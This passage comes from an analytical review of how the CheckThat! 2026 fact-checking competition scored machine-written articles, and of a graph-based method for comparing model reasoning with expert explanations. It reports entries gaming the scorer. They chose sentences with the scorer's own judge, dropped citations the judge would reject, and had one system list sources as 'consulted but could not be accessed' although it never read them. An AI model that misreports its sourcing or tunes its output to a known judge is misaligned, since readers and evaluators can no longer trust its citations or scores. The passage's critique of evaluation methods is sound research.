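There is also no sign that fact-checkers rated any of the entries. Truong and Tian contrast the competition's automatic scoring with the human evaluation of QRAFT. They argue that automatic scoring makes many systems comparable but shifts attention from the quality readers perceive to faithfulness to the sources. A small human evaluation would still be feasible. If fact-checkers rated the three highest-scoring entries and the expert's article for 50 claims, they would read 200 articles, compared with the more than 12,000 that the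 teams submitted.

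## What the CheckThat! 2026 score rewarded

Three of the teams, UTS, DS@GT and SourceMinds, explain in their papers how their systems scored points. The systems range from a program that fills in a template to a chain of five agents that plans an argument before writing. The template program finished second and the chain of agents finished eighth.

### A template in second place

The UTS program writes an opening sentence, one sentence for each source and a closing sentence. For each source, it copies the first usable sentence on the page, skipping menus and similar text, and adds the citation.

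For the claim that unemployment doubled under the governor, the result might include statements that a politician made the claim, that unemployment was 8 per cent in June, that the governor signed a budget on Tuesday, and that the claim is half true. A reader would learn why the claim is half true only if one of the copied sentences happened to explain it.

Galat and Rizoiu then tested changes to this bare template on claims from the validation set, where they had the experts' articles and could compute all four measures. Their final system combines the two changes that helped most.

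| Change | Compared with | Effect on the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Put "According to" and the website's name before each copied sentence | Bare template | +0.020 |
| Let the scorer's own judge choose the sentences | Bare template | +0.015 |
| Both of these changes | Bare template | +0.027 |
| Copy two sentences from each source | Bare template | −0.014 |
| Prefer longer sentences | Bare template | −0.010 |
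| Also name the fact-checking organisation in each sentence | Template with "According to" | −0.020 |
| Reorder the candidate sentences by relevance to the claim | Final system | −0.013 |
| Have Qwen3 8B write the full article | Bare template | −0.026 |
| Have Qwen3 30B write the full article | Final system | −0.070 |
| Have Qwen3 30B write only the opening | Final system | −0.011 |

The phrase "according to" raised citation precision and recall by 0.035 each and entailment by 0.010, so the score rose by (0.035 + 0.035 + 0.010) / 4 = 0.020. Seven eighths of that gain came from the two citation measures, which a small model judges. Perhaps it is easier for this model to confirm that a website says something than that it is true, or perhaps the model just responds to the phrase. The reader gains very little, because the citation already shows which website the sentence comes from.

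The program chooses sentences by running the scorer's own judge, Llama-3.2-1B, with the scorer's exact question. If the judge rejects the first sentence, the program tries the next, and if the judge rejects them all, the program uses the first. This changed at least one sentence in 60 per cent of the articles.

Choosing the sentences most relevant to the claim lowered the score, which is more troubling because an article should use those sentences. Galat and Rizoiu explain that the most relevant sentences are often compound, with hedges and attributions, and that the scorer's models credit them less often than a short, plain opening line. Fact-checkers need hedges and attributions because a claim can be misleading when it leaves them out.

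### Why the model-written drafts scored lower

The results for the Qwen3 drafts are weaker evidence than they look. Galat and Rizoiu write that the loss grew with the larger model, from 0.026 to 0.070. But they tested the 8B model on only 29 claims and the 30B model on 50, and compared them with different versions of the template. They compared the 30B model with their final system, which scored about 0.026 above the bare template on the 200 claims they used for quick tests. Against the bare template, the 30B model's loss would therefore be about 0.044.

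They also give no margins of error for these drafts. Their comparison of the final system with the bare template on 3,372 claims implies that the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of about 0.08 from one article to the next. With the same spread, the 95 per cent margin would be about ±0.029 for 29 claims and ±0.022 for 50. The smaller model's deficit could then be due to chance, and so could the loss from rewriting only the opening, but the larger model's deficit is too big for that. (Freely written articles probably vary more than two versions of a template, so the true margins may be wider.)

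The larger model lost points mainly because it put citations in the wrong format, an error an editor could fix in minutes. Both models date from 2025 and are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the tests provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Galat and Rizoiu say their findings concern "scoring mechanics, not writing quality", and that their template doesn't produce the fluent long-form prose that automated fact-checking journalism needs. They still see drafting by language-model agents, as in QRAFT, as the relevant direction for research.

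### Citing sources that could not be read

The DS@GT team generated its articles with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. A program first set aside any source document that had fewer words than the claim, which it treated as empty, or whose text had little similarity to the claim, which it treated as boilerplate. The model saw only the remaining documents. After the model finished an article, the program added the sentence "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed", followed by citations to every document it had set aside.

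That sentence contradicts itself and can also be false. The similarity test uses only the first 256 tokens of a document, roughly 200 words, so a long report with an unrelated preface could end up on the list even though the program had the full text.

Truong and Tian acknowledge that they added the list to improve the automatic scores and that it "does not reflect genuine engagement" with the sources. Another step with a similar purpose adds a bare citation at the end of the article if the model mentions a source's file name without citing it properly.

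Coverage accounts for nearly all of the team's lead over the baseline:

| Measure | Baseline | DS@GT | Difference | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 0.329 | 0.902 | +0.573 | +0.143 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 | +0.036 | +0.009 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 | +0.017 | +0.004 |
| Entailment | 0.298 | 0.295 | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| Mean | 0.272 | 0.428 | +0.156 | |

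With the baseline's coverage and its own results on the other measures, the entry would have scored 0.285 and finished tenth.

The list of unread sources produced only part of the gain in coverage. The program also gives the model at least one sentence from every readable source, which should lead it to cite more of them. Truong and Tian report no test without the list, so we can't tell how much each step contributed.

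Such a list can raise the score even if the judge rejects it. Suppose an article cites four of its six sources in nine sentences, and the judge accepts three of those sentences. Adding the list creates a tenth cited sentence, which the judge rejects. Precision and recall each fall from 0.33 to 0.30, which lowers the mean by 0.017. Coverage rises from 0.67 to 1, which raises the mean by 0.083, five times the loss.

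Truong and Tian also tested verdict anchoring, in which the model writes towards the known rating. On 200 development claims, the mean rose from 0.313 with a plain prompt to 0.430 with the verdict-anchored one. Entailment, which they had hoped to improve, rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. Most of the improvement came from citation precision, which rose from 0.051 to 0.210, and citation recall, which rose from 0.138 to 0.304.

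They suggest that a model that already has the conclusion can focus more on its citations. This is possible, but if the citation instructions in the two prompts also differed, that could explain the gain equally well.

### Better citations, lower entailment

Of the three teams, SourceMinds did the most to plan an argument. One agent selects evidence. A second writes a plan with an interpretation of the claim, the main reason for the verdict, and three to six supporting points with quotations. A third turns the plan into an article, and a fourth revises it if it has too few citations. The writing model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024.

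The last agent checks the citations with an entailment classifier. It deletes any citation that points outside the supplied evidence. If a factual sentence has no citation, the agent looks for a passage that entails the sentence and adds its source. If a sentence has several sources, the agent removes those that add almost no support.

Compared with the baseline, the system raised citation precision from 0.223 to 0.337, recall from 0.240 to 0.339 and coverage from 0.329 to 0.394. But entailment fell from 0.298 to 0.245. Hasan and colleagues report results only for the complete system, so how much of the improvement came from the audit is unknown.

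The scorer's judge still rejected about two thirds of the cited sentences. One likely reason is that the auditor and the scorer use different models, which can give different verdicts on the same sentence. The audit, as Hasan and colleagues describe it, also has a gap, because it keeps a sentence's only citation if that citation points to a supplied source, whether or not that source entails the sentence.

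### Argument or imitation

Hasan and colleagues conclude that "local grounding does not imply global alignment", meaning that an article can support every sentence with a source and still not reproduce the expert's reasoning from the evidence to the verdict. They note that this fits what professional fact-checkers said about QRAFT's drafts.

The entailment score is poor evidence for this description of their articles, though the description may well be accurate. The UTS template contains no planned argument, yet it scored 0.341 on entailment, almost 0.1 more than the system with an agent for planning the argument. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, since a ten-sentence template article would probably be no longer than a SourceMinds article.

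Galat and Rizoiu attribute high entailment scores to imitation of the experts' style. The gain of 0.010 from adding "According to" supports this, since the phrase adds almost no information, but the effect is small.

They also found that "states that" worked slightly better than "According to" on claims checked by AFP, and they attribute this to AFP's style. But they measured the difference on the test set, where they had no access to the experts' articles and could compute only the citation measures and coverage. None of these involves AFP's prose, so the difference must have another cause, such as the kind of sources AFP uses.

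Better support comes from outside the competition. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports that adding the phrase "the document discusses", which states no fact, to summaries raised their scores on several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. On one of these metrics, the trained version of SummaC, correcting errors did not raise the score at all. The phrase on its own scored more than 0.2 higher, on average, than the real summaries.

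These tests compared summaries with their source texts, while the competition compares two articles, so the effect may be smaller there. ChatGPT, asked directly to rate consistency, was harder to fool. But when a source contradicted what ChatGPT had learned in training, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent otherwise. This matters for fact-checks because their sources often include the false claim.

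The template may also have a high entailment score simply because it copies a sentence from nearly every source the expert used, and the expert probably reported some of the same facts. But citing the sources isn't enough to produce a high score, since the Facty entry covered just as many sources and scored only 0.229.

A simple experiment could help separate the effect of style from that of content. Researchers could keep the template but replace each copied sentence with one from the sources for an unrelated claim. If the entailment score hardly changed, it would be measuring mostly style, but if it fell sharply, content would matter more than Galat and Rizoiu think. Neither result would show that the score can detect an argument, because the articles contain no arguments.

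### When one measure makes up for another

The final score is a plain average, so an entry can make up for bad citations by citing more sources. UCPH RMT came fifth with a coverage of 0.993, although the judge accepted only about 17 per cent of its cited sentences. The extra links don't help a reader who follows one and finds that the source doesn't support the sentence.

Combining the same results differently would have changed the ranking considerably. The table gives each entry's rank among all 11 under four rules. The second rule counts citation accuracy once, through recall, as in the organisers' original plan for three measures. The third uses the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four measures), which falls sharply if any measure is low. The fourth ranks entries by their weakest measure.

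| Entry | Official mean | Citation accuracy counted once | Geometric mean | Weakest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| UTS | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| DS GT CheckThat | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Facty | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| UCPH RMT | 5 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Ro | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Team AKSH | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Sourceminds | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

These ranks use the published averages for each entry. Applying the rules to each article and then averaging could give somewhat different results.

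The rules that penalise a low value correctly rank DS@GT and UCPH RMT lower. But the UTS template stays in the top three under every rule and would have won under the organisers' original weighting.

Minimum thresholds have the same limitation, because they can keep a weakness from being hidden in the mean only if one of the measures detects it. If an entry had to match the baseline on every measure before its mean counted, only UTS, Ro and Team AKSH would qualify. Outsider would drop out because its entailment score is 0.020 too low, and the template would take first place.

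Changing the coverage rule would have a larger effect. The scorer could count a source only if the judge accepts a sentence that cites it, as the wording of the CheckThat! Lab page already suggests. UTS cites almost every source exactly once, so its coverage would fall from 0.996 to about 0.30 and its mean from 0.484 to about 0.31. The DS@GT list would score zero unless the judge accepted the sentence about inaccessible sources. However, even more of the score would then depend on a judge that often rejects sentences copied word for word from the cited page.

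### Tuning to a known judge

A measure becomes less informative once people aim at it directly, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Before the competition, a system that cited 90 per cent of its sources had probably used most of them. Once coverage counted for a quarter of the score, a team could get the same figure by printing a list of the sources, whether or not the system had used them.

Some tuning for the score improves the articles. The DS@GT program also repairs mismatched brackets in citations, which helps readers as well as the scorer. One way to judge a change is to ask whether an editor who knew nothing about the score would want it.

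Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winning entry, Outsider, dropped every citation that the judge would have rejected, which would fit its high citation accuracy and moderate coverage. Suppose an article cites ten sources, one per sentence, and the judge accepts three. Deleting the other seven sentences raises precision and recall from 0.3 to 1 and lowers coverage from 1 to 0.3. If entailment stays the same, the mean rises by 0.175. It is harder to say whether an editor would want this method, because it removes only unsupported statements if the judge is reliable but also removes good evidence if it isn't.

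Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured how much a system can gain from knowing how it will be judged. They built a report-writing system called Crucible and tested it on 19 requests for which human assessors had listed the key facts a good report should contain. A language model judged how many of these facts a report covered and whether its citations supported it. When Crucible used the judge's own prompt to discard weak citations, its score for citation support rose by 18 to 20 per cent. When it also had the prompt for checking facts and the assessors' list, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

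The researchers do not regard these scores as real achievements. They themselves compared a report from the basic system with one from a version that had inside knowledge, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the tuned version's citations more faithful, so the filtering may have brought some real benefit.

They also entered versions of their system in TREC 2025, a series of public evaluations. In one track, filtering with the known judge raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions scored almost the same as each other. In another track, where people checked the citations, scores for different methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the known judge inflated scores, but it does suggest that a judge's scores no longer distinguish systems once they have all used that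 judge to filter their output.

Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which teams submit to a platform without seeing the judge's prompts or the key facts. The CheckThat! organisers withheld the test references and hid the leaderboard until the end, but they released the scorer in advance and used the same one for the test.

Hiding the judge would have prevented UTS from choosing sentences with it. On the validation set, choosing sentences this way added only 0.0075 to the score of the template with "According to", far less than the team's lead over third place. Hiding the judge would not have stopped the DS@GT list, since anyone who knows the formula for coverage can see that citing more sources raises it. A hidden judge also makes honest mistakes harder to find, such as a citation format that the scorer can't read. The organisers could publish the format checker and a practice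 judge, and use a different judge for the final ranking.

### The organisers' case

Each measure has a sensible purpose. The citation measures are meant to check the sourcing of thousands of articles. Coverage discourages systems from ignoring most of the evidence, as the one-prompt baseline in the QRAFT experiment did. A competition based on entailment alone would have rewarded similarity to the expert's text, which Struß and colleagues wanted to avoid.

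Publishing the scorer also had advantages. Teams could test their systems locally and show how particular changes affected the score, as UTS and DS@GT did. Without a public scorer, outsiders would know much less about what the score rewards.

The organisers also knew about the problem of missing arguments, and they had planned a ranking of writing quality that might have exposed it. For future editions, Struß and colleagues want to bring the tasks and their evaluation closer to how fact-checkers work.

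### Expert review of selected entries

Organisers of machine translation competitions have dealt with similar problems for years. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used automatic scores to rank entries in the 2025 competition of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, but the official ranking would come from human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues warned that some teams had optimised their systems for the same metrics, which could inflate their scores. Combining several metrics helped only partly, because the metrics tend to agree with each other and teams may have tuned their systems to the model judges as well.

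The organisers could not have people rate every system, so they typically chose 18 for each language pair. The first eight places went to the best systems that met limits on size and openness, and the rest went to the highest-scoring remaining systems. Even this takes a lot of work. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the human evaluation in 2026 covered 48 systems and 102,060 annotation items. The 2025 competition had partners such as Google and Microsoft, which have far more resources than fact-checking organisations.

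The organisers of a fact-checking competition could manage with far fewer expert ratings if they chose the entries carefully. If experts see only the entries with the highest automatic scores, they may miss a well-argued article with badly formatted citations. The organisers could ask experts to rate the best entry on each measure as well as the top three overall. In 2026 that would have meant only four entries: Outsider, UTS, DS@GT and UCPH RMT.

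Experts could read fewer articles from some systems than from others. The UTS template gives every article the same structure, so a fact-checker could see after reading a few that it does not ensure a coherent argument.

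## Comparing reasoning steps with those of expert fact-checkers

The competition's score doesn't distinguish between fact-checks that make the same argument in different words and those that reach the same verdict through different arguments. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, break each model's explanation into steps and compare them with the steps in an expert's explanation. If the model's argument differs from the expert's, they test it before counting it as a failure. So far they have applied this method to short explanations about health claims, not to full articles.

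### From an explanation to a graph

The expert explanations come from Health Feedback, which describes itself as a worldwide network of scientists who assess influential health coverage (*A global network of scientists fact-checking health and medical news*). Glockner, Hou and colleagues used its reviews to collect false claims that misrepresent a real study they cite (*Missci*, 2024). In a second paper, they linked many of these claims to passages from the studies (*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, 2024).

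Ghafoor and colleagues took 84 of the claims. As the expert reference for each, one researcher copied the part of the review that explains why the study does not support the claim. Three models received each claim and its study, chose between "Correct", "Incorrect" and "Not Enough Information", and gave their reasons in three to ten sentences. Unlike QRAFT and the competition entries, these models had to work out the verdict themselves.

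GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, turned each explanation into a graph with five types of step:

claim → study context → study findings → premise → fallacy

The context covers details such as the study's design and the people or cells it tested. The premise is a sentence stating the mismatch between the study and the claim. The fallacy is the name of the reasoning error, chosen from a list of nine. GPT-5 had to copy the context, findings and premise word for word from the explanation, so that it could not repair a weak argument while extracting it. When an explanation identified several errors, each error had its own path through the graph.

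### One claim, several arguments

One claim in *Missci* is that "hydroxychloroquine is a cure for COVID-19". It goes back to a 2005 study that tested a related drug, chloroquine, against SARS-CoV-1, the virus that causes SARS. In cell cultures, chloroquine reduced infection by half at low concentrations and by more than 90 per cent at high ones. Science Feedback's *Still no evidence that hydroxychloroquine can cure or prevent COVID-19* points out that this is not enough to show that hydroxychloroquine works in people or against the virus that causes COVID-19.

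One path through the expert's argument could look like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hydroxychloroquine is a cure for COVID-19 |
| Study context | The researchers used cell cultures |
| Study findings | Chloroquine reduced infection |
| Premise | A result in cells does not show that a drug works in people |
| Fallacy | Composition: treating what is true of a part as true of the whole |

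A model's path matches the expert's if it has the same fallacy label and similar enough text. Three models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B, judge the similarity of each pair of texts on a scale from 0 to 5. The final score is the one that at least two judges gave, or the median if all three differ. A match requires a score of at least 3, the level at which the texts are roughly equivalent but may differ in important information.

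If there is no match, the path goes through tests for grounding, relevance and sufficiency. A path is grounded if the cited study supports every step. To test this, GPT-5 writes five questions about the content of each step, and a researcher compares the answers found in the path with those in the study. If any pair of answers differs, the path provisionally fails, and the researcher rechecks it by hand. The same three models then score the grounded paths from 0 to 2 for relevance to the claim and for sufficiency, meaning that the steps together justify the verdict "Incorrect", and a path needs a 2 on both to pass.

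These invented premises show how a model's path might fare:

| Model's premise | Fallacy label | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The drug worked in cells, but nobody tested it on patients | Composition | Matches the expert |
| The drug worked in cells, but nobody tested it on patients | Hasty generalisation | No match because of the label, but passes the tests |
| The researchers treated cells they had only just infected, while patients seek help days later | Exclusion | No match, but passes the tests |
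| Only 20 patients took the drug | Hasty generalisation | Fails on grounding, because the study had no patients |
| Low concentrations blocked less of the infection than high ones | Exclusion | Grounded, but fails on sufficiency |

Hasty generalisation means drawing a conclusion from too small a sample, and exclusion means leaving out evidence that counts against the conclusion.

Ghafoor and colleagues use a hydroxychloroquine claim as an example. The expert's explanation contained one path, labelled hasty generalisation. The model's explanation contained a matching path and a second path, labelled exclusion, which passed all three tests.

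### Results on 84 false claims

The researchers compared reasoning in the setting where the models read the whole study and received detailed instructions. They ran each claim three times and used one explanation that reached the verdict "Incorrect".

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" verdicts, average over the runs | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| Claims on which the reasoning matched the expert's | 32.1% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
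| Paths extracted | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Paths that matched the expert's | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Paths that differed but passed the tests | 62.7% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Paths that failed | 18.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% |

Ghafoor and colleagues rank Qwen3-32B, a small open model, first for verdicts. It scored highest, at 77.0 per cent, when given selected passages instead of the whole study. With the whole study, GPT-5 was slightly ahead on average, so the two are best regarded as equal on verdicts.

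GPT-5's lead in matching the experts is more convincing. It matched them on 27 of the 84 claims, while Qwen3-32B matched them on 13, a difference of 17 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 13. Claude's low figure for claims is partly due to its verdicts. It called fewer than half of the claims incorrect, but its paths matched the experts' about as often as Qwen's did.

The three models together produced 369 paths, of which 53 matched an expert's, 251 differed but passed the tests, and 65 failed. An evaluator who accepted only matches would have marked down 316 paths, although about four in five of them passed. The method's main advantage over scoring against a single reference is that a missing match leads to an examination instead of a lower score.

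Earlier evidence also suggests that valid arguments often differ from the reference. For *Missci*, Glockner and colleagues judged 240 model-written premises, each stating the faulty assumption that would lead from a study to a false claim. They found that 112 fitted the argument, but only 68 of the 240 expressed the same reasoning as the reference, so at least 44 fitted the argument using different reasoning. BERTScore was almost no help in finding the premises that matched the reference, as its correlation with the researchers' judgement was only 0.09.

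### Why a low match rate is hard to interpret

A match rate of 19 per cent is less poor than it sounds, because people would not reach 100 per cent either. The annotators who built *Missci* worked from the same Health Feedback reviews, yet each found on average only 72.5 per cent of the reasoning errors in the final version. When at least two found the same error, their agreement on its label was 0.52 (Krippendorff's alpha).

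The labels also overlap. One false claim says that COVID-19 vaccines prevent the body from repairing DNA damage, and cites a study of the virus's own spike protein. A fact-checker could label this ambiguity, because the claim does not distinguish the virus's spike protein from the vaccine's, or false equivalence, because it assumes that both behave alike. Glockner and colleagues accepted either label. Ghafoor and colleagues require the same label for a match, so some of the 251 "different" paths may contain the expert's argument with a different label. Comparing the premises before the labels would show how many do.

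The similarity scale has the opposite weakness, because its description of a 3 includes texts that take different stances on the same point. A path could therefore match an expert's premise that it contradicts. This should be rare, since both explanations argue that the claim is incorrect. But matching paths also skip the grounding test, so an error in a path's account of the study could go unnoticed.

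### How strong the tests are

Much of the grounding result depends on one researcher's judgement. Many paths initially failed the comparison of answers, often because the questions were too general. The researcher then reviewed the failures alone, knowing which model had written each explanation, and restored 70 paths. The paper reports that this raised the share of grounded paths by 5 to 19 percentage points, but its table shows increases of 12 points for GPT-5, 13 for Claude and 31.5 for Qwen. Without this review, the share of all paths that matched or passed could have been as low as 70 per cent for GPT-5, 74 for Claude and 49 for Qwen, instead of 80 per cent or more for each.

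The relevance test excluded almost nothing, since only four of the 290 paths that had passed grounding got less than full marks. Sufficiency excluded more, but the judges were the same three models that had written the explanations, so each model helped judge its own work. They were also given the verdict, "Incorrect", and asked whether the steps justified it. No Health Feedback scientist assessed the alternative arguments, so "valid" here means that a researcher found the path grounded and the models found it sufficient.

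The three tests cover three of the four conditions for a justified verdict set out for the QRAFT trial (support, relevance and sufficiency) but not the fourth, context. The judges of sufficiency see the claim and the extracted steps but not the study, so they cannot notice when the explanation leaves out a finding that would weaken its argument.

### Only false claims

Given the whole study and a short prompt, GPT-5 called 32.5 per cent of the claims incorrect. A detailed prompt, which asked it to look for findings that the claim had distorted or exaggerated, raised this to 74.6 per cent. But every claim in the experiment is false, so a model that answered "Incorrect" without reading anything would get a perfect score. It is therefore hard to tell whether the detailed prompt led GPT-5 to check the claims against the study more carefully or just made it more likely to call any claim incorrect.

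The same problem affects the reasoning. In preliminary experiments, Glockner and colleagues asked models which fallacies a claim contained, and the models found some in 85 to 99 per cent of false claims and 78 to 99 per cent of true ones. Accurate claims are easy to fault because almost every study has a limited sample or leaves something out. Ghafoor and colleagues suggest adding true claims to check the verdicts. True claims would also be a good check on the sufficiency test, because a reliable judge should reject nearly every argument that a true claim is incorrect.

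### What the models may have remembered

The Health Feedback reviews are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. All three models labelled more claims incorrect when given no study: GPT-5 84.9 per cent, Qwen 82.1 and Claude 76.6. These results may reflect memorised reviews, other training data indicating that the claims were false, or a tendency to label health claims in such questions incorrect.

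The studies may also have misled the models. Glockner and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted 3.6 per cent of false claims when it relied on its own knowledge, but 27.4 per cent when it also received passages from the study that the claim misrepresented. For example, a passage reporting that a drug blocks a virus seems to support a claim that the drug is a cure, unless the reader notices what is missing.

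To check for memorisation, Ghafoor and colleagues tried ten newer claims from 2025 and 2026. The models classified seven or eight of them incorrectly. GPT-5's match rate was 64.7 per cent, far above its 19.0 per cent on the main set, though memorised reviews should have had the opposite effect. But 64.7 per cent is what 11 matches out of 17 paths would give, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small. They also say the rates for GPT-5 and Claude may be inflated compared with Qwen's.

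### Who makes the final judgement

Ghafoor and colleagues recommend such systems as aids to explanation, with people making the final judgement. Models still produce arguments that are unsupported, irrelevant or insufficient, and it often takes an expert to tell these from valid alternatives. In the invented example about freshly infected cells, anyone can check when the researchers added the drug, but it takes medical knowledge to decide how much the timing matters for a patient.

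*GroundWork* (2026), on experts who work with arguments divided into claims, evidence and rebuttals, supports this caution. The explicit structure made evidence easier to inspect, but the experts still had to judge a source's authority, its methods and whether it fitted the case. A graph can show an editor where to look, even though the argument in it may still be bad.

### Applying the method to full articles

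Each graph here covers one study, but a fact-checking article usually draws on several sources. Science Feedback's *Process* says its reviews explain the current state of scientific knowledge, which for hydroxychloroquine includes clinical trials in people. An evaluator would therefore have to check every step against all the evidence and record which source supports it.

This would also help with arguments about the quality of a study. In *Missci*, the reviews noted a possible problem with the cited publication for 61 of the 184 claims, for example that it was a preprint or that other scientists had criticised it. A paper may not mention its own retraction, so a fact-checker's good argument that it has been retracted could fail a test against that paper alone.

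Missing information is harder to check. Glockner and colleagues could not link 23 per cent of the experts' points to any single passage in the studies. The most common reason was that the expert had pointed out something the study lacked, such as a comparison group without masks. Confirming this requires reading the whole study, or all six if there are six sources.

The graph would also need to end in something other than a fallacy, because an article about a true claim has no reasoning error to name. A half-true claim would need at least two paths. For the claim that unemployment doubled under the governor, one path would confirm the figures and another would show that neighbouring states had the same rise. Neither path alone justifies "half true", so the judges would have to assess them together, whereas the present method requires each path to be sufficient by itself.

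The graph would not capture everything editors want. An article can include every necessary step but put them in an order that readers can't follow, or it can fail to explain where the claim came from. Fact-checkers would still have to rate structure and background separately.

The 48 articles from the QRAFT trial would be a good place to start, because professionals have already rated them. The draft that gave emissions figures without linking them to the claim about carbon dioxide should produce a graph with findings but no premise. GPT-5 is allowed to copy only sentences from the text, so it could not supply the missing argument. If such gaps appeared mainly in articles that the fact-checkers rated poorly for evidence presentation, the method would have passed a first test on full articles.
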